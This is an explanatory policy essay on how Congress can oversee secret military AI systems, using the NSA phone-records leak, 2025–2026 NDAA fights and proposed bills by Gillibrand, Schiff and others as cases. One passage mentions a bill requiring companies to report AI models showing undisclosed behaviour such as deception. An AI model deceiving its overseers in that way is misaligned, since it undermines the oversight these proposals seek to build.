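The votes do not fully support the conclusion that Congress would have stopped the programme if its members had known about it. About 76% of voting senators backed the 2011 extension after their committee had offered them the document, compared with 62% in the House, whose committee had not offered it to members. Party politics and unread documents may explain some of the difference, but access alone clearly did not turn the Senate against the programme. In July 2013, seven weeks after the leak, the House still rejected a proposal to cut off the programme's funding, by 217 votes to 205.

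The leak allowed voters, companies and judges to take a position on the programme, and allowed members of Congress who opposed it to explain why in public. The law's expiry date then forced Congress to decide. The deadline alone would not have been enough, because Congress had faced one in 2011, while the programme was still secret, and had extended the law.

Leaks are a poor basis for oversight, however. Congress cannot decide when they happen or what they contain. Snowden also exposed surveillance of foreign targets that had little to do with Americans' phone records, and officials said this damaged legitimate intelligence work. He faced charges under the Espionage Act and has lived in Russia since 2013, which will discourage others from leaking. The phone programme had run for almost 12 years by the time he exposed it, and the number of programmes that have never been leaked is unknown.

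An AI system might also be harder to expose. Newspaper readers could understand an order for "all call detail records", but they would learn nothing from a leaked file of a model's parameters. A leaked test report or legal opinion would be more useful. Phrases such as "lawful operational use" and "appropriate levels of human judgment" leave as much room for a secret interpretation as "relevant" did.

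### A law the president does not fully accept

Congress can also write a duty into public law that the executive does not accept. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 passed by 77 votes to 20 in the Senate and 312 to 112 in the House, according to The Washington Times (2025). Both margins were large enough to override a veto. Trump signed the act on 18 December 2025 and listed his objections in the White House's *Statement by the President* (2025).

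He named 25 provisions that require giving Congress information and said he would apply them consistently with his "constitutional authority to withhold information". One of them, section 1622, requires the administration to tell Congress when secret programmes and operations fail or are compromised, which overseers need to know after a mistake. He also said that requirements for notice before certain military actions apply only where notice is feasible. Section 1061, which requires reports of waivers of the autonomous weapons directive, is not on his lists, but the lists are not exhaustive.

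Presidents of both parties have issued such statements, and one does not prove that officials will disobey the law. The events of 2026 are better evidence. The act restricts the Pentagon from cutting American forces in Europe below 76,000 without extensive consultation. In May the Pentagon cancelled the deployment of 4,000 soldiers to Poland, two weeks after announcing that 5,000 would leave Germany. *Pentagon scraps deployment of 4,000 troops to Poland*, a Reuters report in the Spokesman-Review, quotes Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, complaining of "no statutory consultation with us". The Pentagon said it had followed a thorough process. About 80,000 troops were still in Europe in September, so the Pentagon had apparently not gone below the limit.

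That limit may not last. Großwald's *Pentagon Options Would Withdraw 25,000 to 40,000 US Troops From Europe* (2026) notes that it applies only to fiscal 2026 money, and that year ended on 30 September. Congress has to agree to such a condition again each year to keep it in force.

The act also required a classified briefing on the National Defense Strategy by 15 September. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, appeared but did not give the expected update. Kevin Cramer, a Republican senator, called the session "just sort of dodge and punt" in Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties voice criticism about Pentagon briefing*, an Associated Press report. Another Republican, Jim Banks, said Colby had answered all his questions. Roger Wicker, who chairs the committee, declined to discuss a classified session. The public therefore cannot tell who was right. The Pentagon later sent the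 committee a 16-page document, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon policy chief says NATO allies back Europe defence shift*.

### Hegseth's travel budget

Congress made more targeted use of its spending power to get information about the military's strikes on boats that the administration says carry drugs in the Caribbean and eastern Pacific. In September 2025, a second strike on one boat killed two survivors of the first. PBS's *What's in the massive spending bill giving the military more funding* explains that classification didn't keep members of Congress from seeing video of the strike, because they are already cleared and the Pentagon could choose whether to show it. The 2026 act withheld a quarter of Hegseth's travel budget until the Pentagon handed over the unedited videos and the orders behind the strikes.

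Six months later, the senators were still asking for the first video. The Republican-controlled Senate Armed Services Committee proposed raising the freeze on Hegseth's travel funds to 75% and adding the Minab investigation to its demands. Copp and Robertson, in *Senate targets Hegseth's travel in standoff over apparent Iran school attack*, report that the freeze would also cover his deputy and others in his office. They found it unclear how close Hegseth had come to the earlier limit, so it is not publicly known whether the limit affected his travel. They also report that the House draft had a 25% restriction, but The Washington Times (2026) says it had none.

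The penalty was deliberately small. Withholding money for missiles or fuel would hurt the troops, which legislators are reluctant to do in wartime. Withholding travel money does little harm, so it also gives them little leverage. War on the Rocks argued in October 2026 that Congress cannot legally enforce its requirements if the executive ignores them, so it has to rely on appropriations, oversight and impeachment.

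### Votes on the war and on impeachment

In June 2026 the Senate voted 50–48 for a House resolution directing Trump to end hostilities with Iran. According to *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war* (Zengerle, 2026), this was the first time both chambers had passed such an order since the War Powers Resolution of 1973. The White House said the vote meant nothing. Congress had designed these resolutions to take effect without the president's signature, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that a measure must go to the president to have legal effect.

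The administration also argued that the ceasefire of 7 April had stopped the 60-day limit on unauthorised fighting. The fighting resumed on 7 July. Later that month the Senate rejected a further resolution by 49 votes to 47, hours after the House adopted a different one by 214 to 208, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance latest attempt to limit Trump's Iran war powers*. On 24 September the Senate rejected a House-passed resolution by 50 votes to 49. An absent Democrat might have produced a tie, but DeCamp (2026), in *Senate Narrowly Defeats Iran War Powers Resolution*, notes that Vice President JD Vance could have broken it. Senators voted that day without the findings on Minab that the Pentagon had held since April.

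Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican who had lost his primary, then tried to impeach Hegseth. His resolution had eight counts, mostly about the war. It also cited the reported cuts to the Pentagon's civilian-harm office before the Minab strike, according to The Korea Times' *House Republicans quash effort to impeach Defense Secretary Hegseth* (2026). Massie had to rely on press reports of the cuts because the investigation was still secret. The speaker, Mike Johnson, had called an early recess before the elections to avoid a vote on the first version. On 10 November the House voted 211–204 to send the second version to a committee, which effectively killed it, according to NPR's *House votes to effectively end the impeachment effort against Pete Hegseth* (2026). Hegseth called the effort "sabotage" and said he stood behind every operation.

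### January 2027

Democrats take over both chambers on 3 January 2027. By 12 November they had won at least 255 House seats and, with allied independents, at least 55 Senate seats, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). They will choose committee chairs, set hearings and control subpoenas. They will also be able to use the Senate's disclosure procedure without Republican votes if their own members agree to overrule a president on secrecy.

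Democrats will not have enough votes to convict Hegseth or override a veto on their own. Either would take 67 senators if everyone voted, including up to 12 Republicans, and overriding a veto would also take up to 35 Republicans in the House. Must-pass spending bills are their best route to new conditions. One such deal was already under discussion in early December, before funding ran out on the 11th. It could include a vote on ending the war or a limit on buying non-defensive munitions, according to *US defence chief presses for massive Pentagon spending boost* (2026), a Reuters report. The fiscal 2027 defence authorisation bill, with its demands for the Minab report, will lapse if Congress does not finish it before the new members arrive.

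Adam Smith, who is in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee, has named oversight as his top priority. He wants to restore the committee's investigations panel, which Democrats themselves abolished during Trump's first term, according to Akin's *The Investigations Are Coming* (2026). Smith said of his 30 years on the committee, "I don't know that we've ever subpoenaed anybody", but he said it might now have to. Crowell & Moring's *Pentagon Oversight* (2026) warns defence companies that he will probably meet resistance from the Pentagon and turn quickly to its contractors for records. Contractors could supply contracts and emails about AI systems, but probably not the Pentagon's logs of how officers used them.

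## Writing rules for secret AI systems

Committees that want more say over secret AI systems in 2027 already have many drafts to work from. Deeks and Patel have proposed new duties for all agencies that use AI for national security. Five sets of senators' bills, and both chambers' versions of the fiscal 2027 defence authorisation act, would regulate AI at the Pentagon. The bills would mainly control how officials approve, test and use a system, whereas Deeks and Patel focus on what Congress and the public can learn about it.

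### Deeks's framework statute

A framework statute sets standing procedures for a type of government activity, so that Congress does not have to design them case by case. The covert action law and the War Powers Resolution both work this way. Deeks's version for AI, as Patel summarises it, has five main parts:

- limits on how the executive may use high-risk AI systems in national security
- reports to Congress like those for covert actions and risky cyber operations
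- a notice of certain AI decisions, similar to the one in the War Powers Resolution
- a ban on AI in nuclear command and control, the systems through which leaders direct nuclear forces
- a joint committee on AI, with members from both chambers

The statute's effect would depend largely on how it defines "high-risk". If the definition included software that recommends targets, officials would have to tell Congress about a system like Maven, even though an officer still approves each strike.

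The laws that Deeks would copy let the executive judge whether an operation is risky enough to report or counts as "hostilities". Agencies would have less discretion if Congress listed the high-risk uses in the statute instead of letting each agency rate its own systems.

Congress used a joint committee to oversee an earlier secret technology, the American nuclear programme. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had nine members from each chamber and operated from 1946 to 1977. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the programme, had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", a phrase later used in the intelligence laws. The committee could also send bills to both chambers, which joint committees usually cannot do. Its members developed expertise, but critics complained that the committee promoted nuclear power as much as it oversaw it.

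A joint committee on AI could become just as attached to its subject, especially since both parties want to beat China. It would also need some control over money. Otherwise the appropriators could overrule it, as they overruled the Senate intelligence committee on the satellite programme.

Deeks also wants the executive to explain publicly why it uses AI in military decisions, how it tests its data and how it trains staff not to defer to software. Patel thinks such explanations could be valuable or boilerplate, and she is not optimistic, given the agencies' habit of secrecy.

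### Patel's additions

Patel, who works on national security law at the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, proposes giving Congress sources of information beyond the officials who run a system. Her proposal for unclassified summaries of AI inventories relied on the 2024 memorandum that Trump has since rescinded, so Congress would now have to require the inventories as well as the summaries.

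Patel also proposes declassification review for the surveillance court's key rulings on AI. Officials would decide how much of each secret ruling they can publish, usually with parts blacked out. Congress already requires this for other important rulings, and people outside government have learned from them how some programmes work and whether agencies obeyed the court. She argues that if the government can publish this much about programmes it hid for years, it can probably say more about AI than it admits.

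A ruling can only be as informative as the evidence the court receives. Deeks expects judges to ask for a system's training data, parameters and error rates when the government asks to monitor someone. Patel doubts they would and suggests that Congress require agencies to include this information in their applications. The error rates would help a judge most, since the parameters are only a very long list of numbers.

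Patel would extend the court's work to AI used under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the government monitor foreigners abroad without a court order for each person. The programme targeted nearly 300,000 people in 2024 and also collects their communications with Americans. The court already reviews the programme's general rules periodically and could set conditions for AI during those reviews.

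Patel wants Congress to set minimum staffing for the agencies' privacy and civil liberties offices, perhaps tie their budgets to AI spending, and have them answer directly to the committees. Hegseth's cuts to the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams illustrate the need for minimum numbers, because the law required only that a centre exist and did not prevent the cuts. Patel also notes that an agency's chief AI officer has to both promote AI and check that it is safe. Giving the two jobs to different people would remove the conflict, but might leave the safety official with little influence.

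Deeks and Patel both support an independent expert board. Their model is the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which sits inside the executive, has access to secrets, and in 2014 found that the NSA's phone records programme was unlawful. It has also reported on facial recognition at airports. Patel says its mission and resources would have to grow significantly. Its legal mandate covers measures against terrorism, so an AI system for choosing Iranian naval targets would probably fall outside it.

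The board is also easy to disable. In January 2025 Trump dismissed its three Democratic members, which left it without a quorum. Congress could place a new board in the legislative branch, like the GAO, where the president would find it harder to remove members. But intelligence agencies have resisted GAO audits for decades and would probably resist this board too. Congress therefore has to choose between a board with better access and one with better protection from removal, unless it also gives a legislative board a legal right to see classified systems.

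### The Senate committee's text

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version of the defence act 18 to 9 in June 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. Its AI rules, which the Republican majority accepted into the main draft, largely follow a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. They also include substantial parts of a bill by two other Democrats, Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The Arms Control Association points out that the text largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

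| Subject | What the text would require | Main limit for an overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | Staff exercise "appropriate levels" of judgment, and commanders keep ultimate responsibility for the use of force | "Appropriate" still has no minimum standard |
| Supervision | Operators can supervise the system and receive adequate monitoring data | An operator may have seconds for each target |
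| Termination | Operators can intervene or stop the system, and fail-safes allow manual control | Works only if someone notices the error in time |
| Records | The system keeps its target selection data and logic | A neural network may have no readable logic to keep |
| Legality | Systems comply with the law of war, treaties, rules of engagement and Pentagon policy | The Pentagon writes its own policy |
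| Review | The senior review in the 2023 directive becomes law | Pentagon officials still carry it out |
| Testing | The Pentagon's testing office ensures that systems work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt | The office has lost most of its civilian posts |
| Incidents | A repository collects failures, unintended behaviour and near misses | Someone has to recognise and report each one |
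| Nuclear weapons | AI may not make any decision to launch or detonate one | AI could still suggest targets |

The records clause would help an investigator most. Records of the target selection data for the Minab school should include the old database entry, even if nobody could explain the software's ranking. The "near miss" category is also useful because it could cover errors that officials catch before anyone dies. If it extended to chatbots that analysts use, it would include the false report on the Chinese ship.

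If Congress put the review into law, the Pentagon also couldn't end it, along with the reports to Congress, just by rewriting its own directive.

Section 1650 of the Senate bill also covers "derived sourcing requirements" for AI outputs (Bill Sponsor, *Senate Bill 4784*, 2026). A rule requiring analysts to list the sources behind a chatbot's claims might have exposed the error about the ship's cargo much earlier. Other sections would encourage the Pentagon to use AI agents "at scale and speed" and set security standards for them.

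### The House bill and other Senate bills

The House bill's own incident programme would cover AI systems from development through operation. The bill would also create a framework to speed up the approval and deployment of AI models on the Pentagon's shared platforms, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. MeriTalk's accounts of the House bill mention no equivalent to the Senate's rules on human control and targeting records.

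Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democratic senator, introduced the most detailed notification scheme on 2 June. Her *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* lists high-consequence uses in the law itself, including target recommendation, cyber operations with effects outside the Pentagon's networks, and analysis of people inside the United States. Before the Pentagon could use such a system in a real mission, an under secretary, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs or someone more senior would have to confirm in writing that it had passed tests and a legal review. The Pentagon would also have to keep logs, monitor the system continuously and describe in writing how it can fail.

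The Pentagon would have to notify the armed services committees 15 days before the first deployment of each category of high-consequence AI. In extraordinary circumstances it could notify them up to 48 hours afterwards, giving its reasons. The notice would describe the mission, summarise the tests and name the responsible decision-makers. Because only the first deployment in a category requires notice, a monthly update to a targeting model would not. Officials might even argue that a new targeting system required no notice, because the Pentagon already uses AI for targeting.

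Gillibrand's bill would also make AI companies report problems to the Pentagon. They would have 72 hours to report the theft of a model or tampering with its training data, and seven days to report serious vulnerabilities or previously undisclosed behaviour such as deception. The Pentagon would then have seven days to tell the committees, so Congress should hear of a stolen model within ten days of its discovery. The reportable problems mainly concern security and dangerous model behaviour, so a strike that went wrong because of an old database entry would not clearly count unless the defence secretary chose to include it.

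This bill would make most autonomous weapons illegal. The exceptions include semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming weapons. To field any other autonomous weapon, the Pentagon would need Congress to pass a joint resolution naming the weapon and its mission, and the permission would expire after three years.

Adam Schiff, another Democrat, introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* six days later. It covers AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including software that generates or ranks targets. For each engagement or class of engagements, the Pentagon would have to identify a commander who is accountable regardless of how much the AI contributed. The bill would also bar drones that lose contact with their operators from choosing new targets.

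Two of Schiff's requirements respond to known failures. Systems would have to give operators timely feedback on the quality and sufficiency of the data they rely on, which might have revealed how old the Minab entry was. The Pentagon would also have to monitor each system for changes that call for new tests or a new legal review. When a model's maker keeps updating it, such monitoring works better than a single notice at the start.

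Elissa Slotkin introduced a separate bill. According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate committee text is less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic senators' proposals. Gillibrand's bill, for example, would ban the Pentagon from using AI to assign risk scores to people in the United States or map their associations, with exceptions for purposes such as cyber defence and specific threats to its staff or bases.

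The proposals also differ on nuclear weapons. The Senate text bans AI from the decision to launch, an idea that members of both parties proposed in 2023. Gillibrand would also ban it from choosing nuclear targets. Deeks's ban on AI in nuclear command and control could be the broadest, depending on its wording, because those systems also include the sensors that warn of an attack. Warning software could mislead the president by misreading a radar signal, even if the president makes the final decision, but it could also prevent a war by spotting a false alarm.

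Gillibrand's and Schiff's bills apply only to the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA but not the CIA or the FBI. Toh (2025), in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*, explains that the fiscal 2026 defence act requires the heads of intelligence agencies to track the performance of AI systems, including their safety, fairness and lawfulness. He calls this framework "threadbare" compared with the Biden administration's 2024 guidance, which specified risks and ways to reduce them, but he welcomes it because it makes the governance of national security AI a matter of law and not only of executive choice.

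### Where the final act stands

The House narrowly passed its bill on 22 July in a largely party-line vote, as Williams (2026) reported in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*. The Senate has not passed one, though the AI rules are not the reason. On 14 July, a motion to begin debate received 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed. Democrats objected to the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026), and to the level of spending, according to MeriTalk.

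Staff began merging the two bills in September anyway. On 17 November, the law firm Holland & Knight reported in Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) that the four leaders of the armed services committees planned their first meeting for the following week. The firm expected no floor vote before December but thought the act would probably pass after negotiators removed or changed some partisan House provisions. Adam Smith, the senior House Democrat on armed services, was unsure that Trump would sign a compromise.

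By early December there was no sign of a final text, and it was unclear whether the act would support the new military command for autonomous weapons that the Senate bill would establish. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that the Pentagon, in a memo published on 3 December, planned to have a nominee to lead the Autonomous Warfare Command by early January and to set up the command by October 2027. A single command could make oversight easier, because senators could question its commander at a confirmation hearing and appropriators could follow its budget. But targeting software like Maven would probably stay with the regional commands that use it.

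If the act lapses in January, the AI provisions will lapse too. Democrats drafted most of the Senate's text and could reintroduce it once they have the majority.

### How the proposals help an overseer

The table groups the proposals by main mechanism because several bills share the same one. "Evidence" means records or test results that legislators can check for themselves.

| Mechanism | Learn that a system exists | Be briefed | Get evidence | Judge it | Act |
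|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk approvals and reports (Deeks) | Yes | Partly, in writing | No | Yes, against legal limits | Easier if officials break the law |
| Joint committee (Deeks) | Only with a notification duty | Yes, with expert staff | If it has subpoena power | Yes | If it can write bills or control money |
| Published inventory summaries (Patel) | Yes | No | No | A little | Yes, in open debate |
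| Published court rulings (Patel) | Yes, afterwards | No | The court's reasoning | Yes, on legality | Yes, in open debate |
| Stronger internal watchdogs (Patel) | Yes | Yes | Yes, through their reports | Yes, with technical staff | No |
| Expert board (Deeks, Patel) | Yes, if it chooses its subjects | Yes | Yes, if it shares secret findings | Yes | No |
| Targeting records (Senate text, Schiff, Gillibrand) | No | No | Yes, if the Pentagon releases them | Yes | No |
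| Incident tracking (Senate text, House) | Only if Congress sees the entries | No | Some | Partly | No |
| Advance notice (Gillibrand) | Yes, once per category | Yearly | Test summaries only | Partly | 15 days to object |
| Approval by Congress (Gillibrand) | Yes | Yes, through the request | A legal opinion and a case for the weapon | Partly | Yes, by refusing |
| Named commander (Schiff, Gillibrand) | No | Shows whom to question | No | Shows who is responsible | Easier to assign blame |
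| Nuclear ban (Deeks, Senate text, Gillibrand) | No | No | No | Yes, with a clear rule | Easier if officials break it |

The rows on targeting records and incidents depend on the Pentagon sharing what it collects. It has not released the Minab findings, so a duty to keep records would not have been enough to get an answer. Congress would also need to require the Pentagon to hand over the records by a fixed date.

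### Leaks, speed and presidential power

The committees already receive notice of special access programmes 30 days ahead, and a general description of a targeting system is far less sensitive than the time of a raid. Opponents can still argue that advance notice gives an enemy 15 days to learn about a weapon if someone in Congress leaks it. Gillibrand's emergency exception covers the remaining risk, but it also weakens the duty to notify, because the defence secretary would decide what counts as an emergency. He would be most likely to use the exception in wartime, when new systems reach the field fastest.

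Speed is a stronger objection to the limits on weapons. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told senators in May that space-based interceptors might destroy a Chinese hypersonic missile in the first 90 seconds after launch, as The Cipher Brief reported. No human could approve each shot carefully in that time. Under Gillibrand's bill, such an interceptor would probably need a joint resolution, because the exceptions mostly cover systems that protect bases and vehicles with people in them.

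An interceptor takes years to build, so Congress could approve it years before its first use. But the bill also bans developing unapproved autonomous weapons, so the Pentagon might have to ask for permission before it knew whether the design worked. A rule that allowed development but required approval before fielding would answer most of this objection.

Presidents may also object that the commander in chief decides how to fight. The Constitution gives Congress the power to fund the armed forces and to make rules for them, which supports limits on what the Pentagon may buy or field. Congress has a weaker case for directing a particular operation. The president could still sign the law and declare, as Trump did in December 2025, that he would apply its reporting requirements consistently with his powers.

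Congress currently needs two-thirds of both chambers to stop a weapon that the president wants, because he can veto an ordinary bill. Under Gillibrand's approval procedure, the Pentagon would need a majority in each chamber before it could field the weapon, so opponents could block it by defeating the approval vote in either one. The bill limits Senate debate to ten hours, so senators could not delay the vote indefinitely. But it does not guarantee a House vote, so a few House leaders might block a useful weapon by not scheduling the vote.

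### Reports nobody can assess

More reports may not help legislators who lack the time or skill to read them. Patel asks whether members and their staff could evaluate information about AI systems, and whether they would need case studies or simulations of how the systems work. Toh worries that broad terms such as "efficacy" could turn the duties in the fiscal 2026 act into box-ticking. For example, an agency could report that a system is safe and fair without giving its error rate.

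A law can require figures that are harder to fudge, such as the number of tests, the failures in each type of terrain and weather, and the model version. Cleared engineers could then check a sample of the results, or watch the system in an exercise with planted errors. Gillibrand's bill requires only a summary of the tests. Engineers could also check the logs she would require, if the committees or an expert board could see them.

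Congress has trouble getting reports it has already ordered. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, notes that the Senate bill has many provisions restricting officials' travel until they meet set objectives. One would withhold a quarter of the travel money for the defence secretary's office until he delivers seven items on Asia and other subjects, including a report that was due in December 2024. The bill would also repeal some reporting requirements. Fewer reports with more numbers in them would be easier to read and enforce.

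### Rules that the executive interprets in secret

The phone records programme showed that a public law can have a secret interpretation. The same could happen to the Senate text, because it keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and requires compliance with Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can change. Michael expects the directive on autonomous weapons to change more often than in the past. If lawyers decided in a classified opinion that ten seconds of human judgment per target was appropriate, most legislators would have no way to know.

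The Pentagon has a good reason to keep the phrase flexible, but Congress could still set minimum requirements for particular situations. For a planned strike on a building, for example, it could require an officer to check a recent image and the date of the underlying intelligence.

Schiff's bill would also require weapons to follow the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI and its plan for responsible AI as they stood on 1 January 2025, so later revisions could not weaken the legal standard. The Pentagon would have to publish any revision 30 days before it took effect. This method works for principles that are already published, but not for a classified opinion about what those principles mean.

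Patel's review of court rulings would address secret interpretations of surveillance law. Targeting has no equivalent court, so its secret interpretations are in opinions by government lawyers. Gillibrand's bill would require the Pentagon's general counsel to send the armed services committees a legal opinion, in a classified annex, with each request to field a banned weapon. Congress could extend that duty to every opinion that interprets the new AI rules and require a public summary of each one. Presidents would probably resist, as Obama did when he withheld his legal opinions on killing American citizens abroad until the Senate could hold up a nomination.
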